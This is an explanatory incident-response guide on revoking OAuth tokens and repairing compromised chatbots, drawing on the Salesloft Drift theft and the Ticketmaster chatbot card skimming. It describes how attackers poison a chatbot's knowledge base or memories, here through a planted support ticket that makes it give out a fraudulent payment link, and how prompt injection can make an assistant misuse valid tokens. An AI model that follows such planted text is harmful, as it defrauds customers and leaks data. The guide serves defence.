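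Before OAuth, applications often asked for the user's password and had to store it. The password gave them broad access to her account, and she could shut out one application only by changing it, which shut out all the others too. With tokens, she can remove one application and leave the rest connected. But changing her password may not remove an assistant that uses a token, because not all services cancel connected applications' tokens after a password change.

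| Credential | Who normally holds it | What cancels it | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The user | Changing it | Existing logins and connectors' tokens |
| Login cookie, which keeps a browser signed in | The user's browser | Signing out, on all devices if someone may have copied it | Connectors' tokens |
| Access token | The chatbot's operator | Expiry, or revocation where the service supports it | The refresh token, which can produce another |
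| Refresh token | The chatbot's operator | Removing the chatbot in the other service, or revocation by the operator | An access token it has already produced |
| API key | The operator or a developer | Deleting it at the service that issued it | Other keys, including any that a thief created |

A customer using a shop's chatbot usually has nothing to revoke. The shop connected the chatbot to its own order system, often with a single credential that covers every customer, and only the shop or its supplier can revoke that credential.

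### How long a thief keeps access

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), published as RFC 7009, describes how an application can cancel its own tokens. The chatbot's server sends a token to the issuer, which checks that the token belongs to that chatbot and then invalidates it. The standard requires issuers to support cancelling refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. When a refresh token is cancelled, an issuer that supports both should also cancel every access token that came from the same approval. Issuers don't have to cancel the refresh token when an access token is cancelled, so an operator who cancels only the access token may leave the refresh token working.

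Suppose an email service issues a one-hour access token at 12:00. A thief copies it along with the refresh token, and the service cancels the refresh token at 12:10.

If the email service checks only the signature and expiry time in the access token, the thief can read mail until the token expires at 13:00. The signature proves that the issuer created the token and that nobody has altered it, so the service doesn't contact the issuer and keeps accepting the token after the cancellation. If the service instead checks the token with the issuer at every request, as some do, and the issuer cancelled the access token too, the thief's access ends at 12:10.

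| What the issuer cancels at 12:10 | How the email service checks access tokens | When the thief loses access |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh token only | Either way | 13:00 |
| Both tokens | By signature | 13:00 |
| Both tokens | By asking the issuer | 12:10 |
| Access token only | By asking the issuer | Not until someone cancels the refresh token or it expires |

The 13:00 limit assumes that the thief hasn't already used the refresh token. If he used it at 12:09, he has an access token that works until 13:09. He can keep access for up to one token lifetime after the revocation, which is a good reason for issuers to make access tokens short-lived. With five-minute tokens, he would be out by 12:15. Even when a service checks with the issuer every time, the revocation may take a short time to reach all the issuer's servers.

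A stolen refresh token may not work on its own, because a chatbot that runs on a server normally has to identify itself to the issuer with client credentials, a password or key belonging to the application. The chatbot's developer can block all the stolen refresh tokens at once by changing these credentials, which Hardt notes is much faster than revoking the tokens individually. Access tokens the thief already has may still work until they expire, and changing the credentials achieves little if the thief is still inside the system that stores the new ones.

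### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is a Salesloft chatbot that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support requests. Each business operated its own chatbot, but Salesloft held the tokens for these connections, so thieves who broke into Salesloft could reach the records of hundreds of businesses.

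The break-in began months before the thefts. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that Salesloft hired to investigate, dated the start to 22 March 2025. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, its page for security announcements, the intruders had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June, downloaded code and added a guest user. They then got into Drift's systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform, and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

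CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders entered the GitHub account. In a later summary, Mandiant said the intruders used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens, but did not say how they got them.

From 8 to 18 August 2025, the thieves used the Drift tokens to copy records from Salesforce. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report by Google's threat researchers, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded that the thieves mainly wanted credentials. After copying the data, the thieves searched it for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service.

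Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, though some may have lost nothing. The security news site teiss later reported roughly 760 companies and 1.5 billion records, but neither total appears in Google's report or Salesloft's announcements.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, published a timeline of the theft from its Salesforce records. The thieves first got in on the evening of 12 August. Over the next two days they counted accounts, studied how the support team handled cases and checked how many requests Salesforce would allow. About two days later, they returned and measured how much data they were about to take. On 17 August they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. They deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare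 reconstructed it from other logs.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, three days after Cloudflare lost its data. Cloudflare heard about the problem on 23 August. An earlier revocation would have helped only if it had taken effect quickly. In the example above, the thief keeps access for 50 minutes after the revocation, long enough to repeat the Cloudflare export 14 times.

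Having someone approve each response would probably have been too slow as well. In *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident*, Foulger (2026) describes a similar intrusion on 18 August at a customer of her employer, the security company Darktrace. Within a minute, the thieves logged in, started what looked like an export and sent a request to delete something. Darktrace's software suggested disabling the account they were using, but the customer had set the software to wait for a person's approval. The deletion request helped prompt that suggestion, so the data may already have been stolen by then.

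### How the number of exposed connections grew

Salesloft first announced that the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce, and Google's original report repeated this. Google corrected it on 28 August. The thieves had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

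Nobody had notified the software company Elastic that it was affected, but it checked anyway. It found that the thieves had not reached its Salesforce records, but that one of its email accounts had been exposed through Drift Email.

On the day of Google's correction, Salesforce cut its connection with Drift and then with all of Salesloft's products, according to Martin in *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks*. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, which removed the chatbot from customers' websites until 16 September.

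Salesloft changed the client keys it managed for OAuth connections, which it said invalidated all the affected tokens. It couldn't cancel the API keys that some customers had used to connect Drift to other services, so those customers had to cancel them at the services that issued them. A customer who read that Salesloft had revoked "all" tokens and did nothing more could have left a stolen API key working.

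### Keys inside the stolen records

Customers sometimes paste a password or key into a support request. Cloudflare doesn't ask for such secrets, but when it searched its stolen support cases, it found 104 API tokens that it had issued to customers. Revoking Drift's access to Salesforce didn't disable these tokens, because they gave access to Cloudflare accounts. Cloudflare replaced all 104 and found no suspicious activity connected with them.

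Cloudflare could cancel those tokens because it had issued them. Only the customers or the issuing companies could replace any other credentials in the same messages, so Cloudflare urged customers to change every credential they had ever shared through its support system.

Larsen and colleagues recommend searching for words such as "password", "secret" and "key", for the addresses of company login pages, and for the four letters that begin long-term AWS key identifiers. They also suggest TruffleHog, a free tool that finds secrets in text. The thieves seem to have used it too, judging by Cloudflare's logs. On 9 August, three days before the thieves entered Cloudflare's Salesforce records, someone used TruffleHog to test a Cloudflare customer's API token, but the token was invalid. Replacing a credential promptly makes the old one just as useless to a thief who finds it later.

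A stolen credential can lead to another company's data, which may contain more credentials. In November 2025 Salesforce noticed unusual activity and revoked tokens belonging to Gainsight, another company whose applications connect to Salesforce. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* linked this to the Drift theft. According to teiss, Gainsight had already confirmed that it was compromised through tokens stolen in that theft. The extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have used secrets from the Drift data to reach the Salesforce systems of another 285 companies. That number is unconfirmed, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate. But Gainsight's own account shows why revoking the first set of tokens was not enough.

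### What revocation can't do

Revoking access stops future requests but doesn't recover data already copied, so the thieves still had Cloudflare's support cases after 20 August. An operator still has to work out what was stolen and warn the people affected.

Revoking a token does not remove an injected instruction. If an attacker has planted an instruction in an assistant's memory and the user reconnects her mailbox, the same instruction can make the assistant misuse the new token. She therefore needs to clear the memory, custom instructions and scheduled tasks before she reconnects anything.

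Reconnecting too early is also risky after a theft. In its first notice, on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to disconnect Salesforce from Drift and reconnect it, which gave Drift new tokens. Mandiant later dated the end of the intrusion to 5 September, so customers who followed the notice immediately may have put new tokens into a system that the intruders could still reach. Neither Salesloft nor Google has reported that anyone stole the replacements. But the customers had no way to know that the system was safe, and Salesloft later advised them to treat every Drift connection as potentially compromised.

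An intruder can also create a new way in before losing the old one. Foulger writes that the intruders made at least one new user account, which could have let them return after the revocation. She dates this to early September, whereas Salesloft's announcements mention only the GitHub guest user, which the intruders added between March and June. Whichever date is right, cancelling OAuth tokens would not have removed such an account, so someone had to find and delete it.

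### Stolen tokens and misused tokens

The Drift thieves took tokens and used them from their own computers. In a prompt injection, the attacker may never see a token. The chatbot uses the valid token it already has to do something the attacker wants, such as forwarding an email. In EchoLeak, for example, Microsoft's Copilot retrieved confidential files using access that the employee was supposed to have.

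| | Stolen token | Misused token |
|---|---|---|
| Where the requests come from | The thief's computer or a server he rents | The chatbot's usual servers |
| Effect of shutting down the chatbot | None on the thief | Ends the misuse |
| Effect of revoking the token | Ends the thief's access, perhaps after a delay | Cuts the chatbot off from that service |
| Before reconnecting | Remove the thief from wherever the chatbot's tokens are stored | Remove the injected instruction |

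The source of the requests is therefore a useful clue. Salesloft published a list of the internet addresses that Drift used and told companies to treat a successful connection from any other address as suspicious. That check could expose a thief working from elsewhere, but it would miss a misused token, because its requests would come from listed addresses. It could also miss an intruder working from inside the chatbot's own servers. To find a misused token, the operator has to compare the chatbot's tool calls with what users asked for.

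Replacing a misused token with a new one that has the same access doesn't help by itself. Revoking the misused token is still the right choice if the chatbot won't stop, or if the injected instruction may be in the chatbot's memory or in the connected account. For example, disconnecting a mailbox cuts the chatbot off from both a hostile email and the private messages it could leak.

Revoking a token also makes sense when nobody can tell whether it leaked. A well-designed chatbot keeps tokens away from the model, but a faulty tool might have copied one into the conversation or a log. If a single user revokes a token by mistake, little harm is done, since she can usually reconnect in a few minutes. An operator who revokes access can interrupt service for every customer, but can sometimes remove only the permission the chatbot is misusing. For instance, a support chatbot that can no longer send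 email may still be able to look up orders.

Revoking the connector's token adds little if the injected page affected only one chat, and in that chat the assistant had no access to the connector and saved nothing.

### Steps for a user

1. Disconnect the service in the chatbot's settings. This should stop the chatbot from using the connection, but it may only delete the chatbot's own copy of the tokens. Under RFC 7009 the chatbot can ask the issuer to cancel them, and the user normally can't see whether it did.
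2. Open the other service directly and remove the chatbot there. Email and file-storage services usually list applications with access to an account in their security settings. Removing the chatbot from the list withdraws the approval itself, so it should also stop a thief who has copied the refresh token. If the user has time for only one of these two steps, this is the better one.
3. Write down the time, then check the account's activity as after any suspected compromise. For file storage, this means downloads and newly shared files. She should also look for connected applications she doesn't recognise.
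4. Check again a few hours later. An access token may keep working until it expires, so activity soon after the disconnection doesn't necessarily mean that removing the chatbot failed. If it continues into the next day, she should contact the service, because the intruder probably has another way in.
5. Replace any passwords or keys that the chatbot could have read in the account. Disconnecting the chatbot doesn't cancel them.
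6. Reconnect only when the operator has explained what it fixed, and after clearing anything suspicious that the chatbot saved. If the connector offers a choice of permissions, permission to read messages is safer than permission to read and send them.

### Steps for an operator

An operator should first list the chatbot's connections and record, for each one, the type of credential, what it gives access to, who issued it and who can cancel it. Drift's administrators could see their connections on a settings page, but such a page won't show keys that employees have put in code or support requests.

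The inventory also needs to cover tools that employees have connected on their own. In April 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported that an intruder had stolen OAuth tokens from the AI company Context.ai and appeared to have used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web-hosting company. Vercel wasn't a customer of Context.ai, so a list of Vercel's suppliers would not have revealed the connection. Microsoft (2026) describes other campaigns between mid-2025 and mid-2026 in which attackers abused trusted OAuth connections to reach companies' data in services such as Salesforce.

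The operator should then revoke the credentials, starting with those that can do the most harm. It should cancel refresh tokens as well as access tokens and delete API keys at the services that issued them. If the chatbot's supplier manages the client credentials, the operator needs to ask the supplier to change them. Disabling the chatbot's account in the connected service adds protection. Cloudflare disabled its Drift user account, revoked the associated client ID and secrets, and removed all Salesloft software and browser extensions.

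After a key is stolen, the operator should cancel it before installing a new one, because the thief can use the old key until it is cancelled. The chatbot may be unavailable until the new key is in place. During routine maintenance, an operator might install the new key first to avoid this interruption.

The operator should issue replacement credentials last, once it has reason to believe that the intruder can't read them. Cloudflare disconnected every outside application from Salesforce, not only Drift, and gave each one new secrets when reconnecting it. It now replaces those secrets every week. It also advises companies to give each application only the access it needs and to accept requests from applications only if they come from known internet addresses. The address restriction could have blocked the Drift thieves, who connected from rented servers and an anonymising network.

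Finally, the operator should confirm that the old credentials fail, because the issuer can report success without revoking them. RFC 7009 requires the issuer to reply with code 200 both when it has cancelled a valid token and when it has received an invalid one. If an engineer pastes a token with one character missing, the issuer returns code 200 and the real token keeps working. Code 503 means that the token still exists and the operator has to try again.

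To test the revocation, an investigator can send the old access token to the service with a harmless request and the old refresh token to the issuer. Both should produce an error. The chatbot's normal software shouldn't run this test, because the standard forbids it to use a token after receiving confirmation that the token was revoked. The investigator should repeat the test after several minutes in case the revocation hasn't yet reached some servers.

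If only the old access token still works, the operator can wait for it to expire or ask the service to block it sooner. If the refresh token still works, the issuer will send the investigator a new access token, and the operator has to cancel that one too. API keys need the same test, since many have no expiry date and a forgotten one could work for years.

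## How an operator contains and repairs a compromised chatbot

Cancelling stolen credentials keeps a thief out of the connected accounts, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from giving customers harmful answers. Suppose a customer phones an online retailer because its chatbot told her she owed £2.99 for a second delivery attempt. The chatbot gave her a payment link, but the web address wasn't the retailer's.

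### Confirming the report

The employee who takes the call should ask for a screenshot, the time of the chat and the link's address, without opening the link. A strange address doesn't prove an attack, because many shops take payments through another company's website. The retailer can check the address against its list of payment suppliers and ask the delivery company whether it charges such a fee.

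In this case nobody recognises the link. The retailer searches its chat log and finds that the chatbot has given out the same link in 48 conversations since Saturday morning. That is enough evidence to act on before anyone knows the cause.

If the log had shown no such link, the customer might have used a fake copy of the site, or altered web code might have added the link in her browser after the model wrote a normal answer. An employee could check by opening the real site in an isolated browser and comparing the answer on the screen with the one in the log.

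### How much to switch off

| Choice | What it stops | Cost | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one link | Further copies of that address | Almost none | The same fraud with another address or a phone number |
| Remove one document | Answers based on that document | The loss of any useful information in it | Everything, if the retailer picked the wrong document |
| Switch off tools but keep answering | Emails, refunds and account lookups | Customers can't check their orders in the chat | False links in answers |
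| Hand over to staff | All the model's answers | Staff time and queues | Altered code in the chat window |
| Shut the chatbot down and remove its code from the site | The model's answers and the web code | No chat service, and more phone calls | Fraud against customers who already have the link, and any use of stolen credentials |

Suppose the chatbot handles 100 conversations an hour and gives out the false link in two of them. Each hour of delay exposes two more customers. Moving every conversation to staff would stop this, but at five minutes per conversation, it would keep more than eight people busy.

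The retailer should start by blocking links, which is much cheaper and takes minutes. Allowing only links to its own site and approved suppliers is safer than blocking one address, because the attacker may have prepared others. The retailer should also remove the chatbot from its payment and login pages immediately, since customers can use those pages without it.

The chatbot could still tell people about a false fee and give them a phone number to call. Until the retailer finds the cause, it can send questions about delivery to staff and let the chatbot answer the rest. If the false link still gets through, or if someone may have altered the web code, the retailer should shut the chatbot down. It should do the same if the chatbot has a tool for moving money that nobody knows how to switch off separately.

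### What to copy before changing anything

Blocking a link destroys no evidence, so it needn't wait. Before deleting anything or restarting the chatbot, the retailer should copy:

- The full records of the affected conversations, including retrieved passages and tool results.
- The system prompt, model version and settings, with the history of changes to them.
- The knowledge base and the documents it came from.
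- Any memories the chatbot saved during or after the affected conversations.
- The chat window's code, downloaded several times, because a supplier's servers may not all deliver the same file.
- The login records of every account that can edit any of these.

Someone should record when each copy was made and calculate its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The copies will contain private conversations, so few people should have access to them. If the log deletes old entries automatically, the retailer should pause the deletion and ask the chatbot's supplier to do the same.

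### Removing the cause

The retailer searches the copies for the false address and finds it in a support ticket. Its chatbot learns from resolved tickets, and on Friday someone submitted one that looked like advice about delivery fees. Software added it to the knowledge base overnight. Ahmed and colleagues list support tickets among the legitimate channels an attacker can use to plant text. The retailer runs the customers' questions with and without the ticket and confirms that it is the cause.

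The repair would be different if the search had led somewhere else.

| Place of compromise | Repair | Effect of a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | Delete the text from the source, the search index and any stored answers | None, because the chatbot retrieves the text again |
| Memories of many users | Stop using memories, delete the poisoned entries, then switch memory back on | None, because the entries are in storage |
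| System prompt | Restore an earlier version and secure the account that changed it | The chatbot reloads the altered prompt |
| Web code | Replace the altered file and force browsers to discard saved copies, or remove the code from the site | None, because browsers still receive the altered file |
| Model | Return to a version whose files match a trusted hash, or ask the provider to do so | The server loads the same model |

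Restarting a chatbot clears the running program's working memory. This can end an attack that exists only in a current conversation, provided the software doesn't reload that conversation afterwards. In the five cases in the table, however, the harmful text or code is stored, and the chatbot or browser loads it again. A restart may also erase evidence. It can seem to have worked when it hasn't, because the false link appears in only some answers and may be absent from the first few the retailer checks.

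Poisoned memories are the hardest to clean up. The model may have saved the false claim in different words for each customer, so a search for the address may miss some copies. The retailer can use its log to list the sessions in which the chatbot read the ticket, then examine the memories saved during them. If the log doesn't show which sessions those were, the retailer may have to delete every memory saved since Friday, including some genuine customer preferences.

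A model is easier to check if the operator stored hashes of its files beforehand. anas_hadidi recommends this, along with digital signatures and checks while the model is running. But an operator that uses a provider's model over the internet doesn't have the files and depends on the provider to check them.

After deleting the ticket, the retailer has to stop adding new ones to the knowledge base automatically, or the attacker can submit another. An employee could approve tickets before they are added, or the chatbot could use only articles that staff have written.

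### Testing before reopening

A few clean answers prove little, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

The retailer should first test a copy of the compromised chatbot, in isolation, to check that the test can detect the problem. It runs 60 real customer questions about delivery five times each, with the same settings as the live chatbot. The compromised copy gives the false link in 54 of the 300 runs. If it had never given the link, a clean result from the repaired version would be very weak evidence that the repair worked.

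The repaired chatbot gives the link in none of the 300 runs. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The retailer can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1% for questions like these. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a quick estimate of this limit. About 130 customers a day ask about delivery, so at a rate of 1% the chatbot would still mislead about one a day. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the retailer would need about 3,000 clean runs.

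These figures apply only to the questions in the test. Another poisoned ticket about refunds could go unnoticed, so the retailer should also search the knowledge base for other links to unknown sites and other tickets from the same sender. It can then reopen the chatbot to a tenth of its visitors and keep the link filter on. If the filter removes a false link, the retailer learns that the repair failed without exposing a customer to the fraud.

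### Finding and telling the people affected

The log shows who received the link, but it may not show who opened it. The retailer also can't see who paid, because the money went to the fraudster. The retailer should therefore warn everyone in the 48 conversations, and any customers whose conversations are missing from the log, without waiting for complaints. It can put a notice on its website for visitors who never gave their names.

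The warning should include the false address as unclickable text, the dates when the chatbot gave it out, and advice for customers who entered card details to call their card issuer. It shouldn't link to a form or payment page, because customers need to be able to tell it from a phishing message. The retailer should also report the false site to its hosting company, since customers who saved the link can still open it after the chatbot stops giving it out.

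### What incident guidance covers

NIST, the US standards agency, published general advice on computer incidents in April 2025 as SP 800-61r3. NIST recommends that organisations prepare, preserve evidence, contain an incident, remove the cause and check restored systems before returning to normal. The retailer's steps follow this order. SP 800-61r3 leaves out detailed procedures because they vary too much between technologies, and it doesn't cover how to find a poisoned memory or how many clean answers a chatbot should give before it reopens.

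Two guides from 2025 deal with AI specifically. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes software-security advice, adapts incident response to applications built on generative AI. The *AI Incident Response Framework* from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, includes playbooks for particular attacks, such as poisoning the data that a chatbot retrieves. Both supplement ordinary incident response. An operator with no incident plan could start with NIST's list of tasks, then use these guides to work out where to find evidence in a chatbot and which parts need repair.

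The Microsoft playbook described earlier is more useful for investigating than for repairing. None of its five steps covers warning customers, perhaps because its example involves a company's own employee.

### When the law requires notification

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it require a company to report a personal data breach to the regulator "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after becoming aware of it, as quoted in Stephenson Harwood's *An analysis of the Monetary Penalty Notice* (2020). The company doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk to people is high, it normally has to tell them as well. A supplier that handles personal data for the company must tell the company of a breach without undue delay.

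European regulators count the 72 hours from when a company is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, which may be later than the first complaint. They allow a short investigation to establish this. The company can send an incomplete report and add details later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so companies in the EU should check which version is in force.

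The retailer's incident may or may not be a personal data breach. If customers typed their card numbers into a fraudster's website, the retailer never held those numbers. But if the chatbot put a customer's name or order number in the link, it disclosed the retailer's own customer data. The retailer should ask a lawyer on the first day and record its reasoning whichever way it decides, and it makes sense to warn customers in either case.

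A company's duty to keep data secure applies if the data are personal from the company's point of view, whether or not hackers could identify anyone. MLex's *Currys faces setback as UK court upholds privacy watchdog appeal* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal held this in a ruling on a 2017 cyberattack.

### Card theft through Ticketmaster's chatbot

In 2018 banks, card companies and members of the public warned Ticketmaster for more than ten weeks before it found card-stealing code in its chatbot. The fullest account is the *Penalty Notice* (2020) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK.

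The chatbot, supplied by Inbenta, matched customers' questions to help articles. Ticketmaster had put it on several pages of its website, including the payment page. When a customer opened one of those pages, her browser downloaded the chatbot's code from Inbenta's servers. An attacker broke into those servers and added code that copied whatever she typed into the page and sent it away. This could include her name, address, password, full card number and security code. On some pages the chatbot ran by default, so the attacker could steal her card details even if she didn't use it.

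The theft began in February 2018. According to Ticketmaster, Inbenta knew by 20 February that someone might have tampered with its code. Ticketmaster itself began receiving warnings in April.

| Date in 2018 | Warning | Ticketmaster's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–19 April | The British bank Monzo shared evidence linking fraud to Ticketmaster's site | Told Monzo that it had found no breach and that no other bank had reported a similar pattern |
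| 19 April–1 May | Commonwealth Bank of Australia reported suspected fraud on 198 accounts, then sent data on 1,756 fraud victims | Hired four forensic firms to investigate the Australian case |
| 6–9 May | A Twitter user reported an infected line in the chatbot's code | Replied that it was the help widget and "not a virus" |
| 10 May | Visa warned that malicious third-party content could be the cause | Passed the warning to its investigators, who didn't find the code |
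| 31 May–6 June | Customers' antivirus software flagged the chatbot | Contacted Inbenta, which called one alert a mistake, then extended the investigation to all its sites |
| 22 June | Barclaycard reported about 37,000 cases of fraud | Found the malicious code the next day |

A Monzo customer mistyped her card's expiry date on Ticketmaster's site, so the payment failed. A fraudster later tried to use the card with the same wrong date. This gave Monzo unusually good evidence, because it is hard to see where the fraudster could have got that date except from what she typed on the page.

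The Twitter user was just as specific. After Ticketmaster replied, he explained that an extra line, absent from other companies' copies of the chatbot, was sending information to an outside website. He had also noticed that two of Inbenta's servers were delivering different files, only one of which was infected.

On 8 June the investigators reported that they had scanned 117 terabytes of data and found no malware. They may have searched the wrong systems, because the chatbot's code went straight from Inbenta to customers' browsers and was never on Ticketmaster's systems. A test payment would have been more informative, but by the ICO's count, Ticketmaster did not put a payment through its own page and watch where the data went until about nine weeks after Monzo's warning.

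Monzo acted without waiting for Ticketmaster to find the cause. On 19 and 20 April it decided to replace 6,000 cards that customers had used on the site, and a week later it reported a sharp fall in fraud. Ticketmaster could have taken the chatbot off its payment page then, while it continued investigating. It disabled the chatbot's code on most of its sites on 23 June, within a day of Barclaycard's message, and notified the ICO that night. By 28 June it had emailed about 9.4 million customers who might be affected. Barclays put the number of compromised cards at about 60,000.

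### The fine and the appeal

The ICO fined Ticketmaster £1.25 million in November 2020 for failing to keep personal data secure. It had proposed £1.5 million but reduced the fine, at least partly because of the pandemic's effect on the business. The fine excludes the first three months of the theft, which came before the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018.

Ticketmaster blamed Inbenta, which had promised in its contract to keep the software free of malware. Ticketmaster also called the attack new and unforeseeable. The ICO rejected both arguments. It cited articles going back to 2014 about the danger of running other companies' code on sensitive pages, and said a contract was no substitute for technical protection. Inbenta's chief executive said the company would have advised against using the chatbot on a payment page, but emails that Ticketmaster gave the ICO suggest Inbenta probably knew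 it was being used on one.

The simplest protection would have been to leave the chatbot off the payment page. Ticketmaster could also have used subresource integrity, which makes a browser compare a file's hash with a stored one and refuse to run the file if they differ. Ticketmaster objected that it would have to update the hash whenever Inbenta changed the code, but it didn't know how often Inbenta did so. Subresource integrity would have given incomplete protection, but by Ticketmaster's own figures more than half of its customers would have benefited.

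The ICO had also provisionally found that Ticketmaster reported the breach too late, but dropped this finding from its final decision. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, thinks Ticketmaster persuaded the ICO to do so, partly by arguing that the ICO had applied the wrong test for when a company becomes "aware" of a breach. The case therefore doesn't settle how many warnings from banks are enough to start the 72-hour reporting period.

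Ticketmaster appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, where its lawyers maintained that the attack had not compromised its own systems (*Ticketmaster UK Ltd v The Information Commissioner*, 2021). In April 2021 the tribunal paused the appeal to wait for the outcome of a High Court claim by 795 customers (Hunton, *Ticketmaster Appeal of ICO Fine Stayed by UK Tribunal Until 2023*). The claim grew to more than 1,000 people and ended in a confidential settlement without any admission of liability, as Clark reported in February 2022 (*Ticketmaster settles UK data breach class action lawsuit*). About three months later, Ticketmaster dropped its appeal and agreed to pay the full fine (Decision Marketing, *Ticketmaster drops GDPR appeal and pays £1.25m fine*). It also settled with Inbenta, so neither the tribunal nor the High Court decided whether Ticketmaster could have foreseen the attack.

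### Getting a warning to someone who can act

Ticketmaster received several accurate warnings, including one that named the chatbot and described what the extra code did. Anyone who receives such a warning, whether on social media, by phone or from a bank, needs a way to reach someone who can switch the chatbot off immediately, without first proving there was an attack. If the warning turns out to be wrong, the retailer loses its chatbot for a few hours, but customers can still pay without it.

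The operator shouldn't rely solely on the supplier's opinion about whether the chatbot is compromised, because the supplier itself may have been compromised. When an antivirus program flagged Ticketmaster's site, the chatbot's supplier, Inbenta, said the alert was an error, and the code stayed on the payment page for another 17 days. The operator should examine the code or hire someone independent to do it, and keep the chatbot off sensitive pages until it knows whether the code is safe.

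A retailer can test its arrangements by having someone send a practice warning to its social media account on a Saturday night and timing how long the warning takes to reach the person who can switch the chatbot off.
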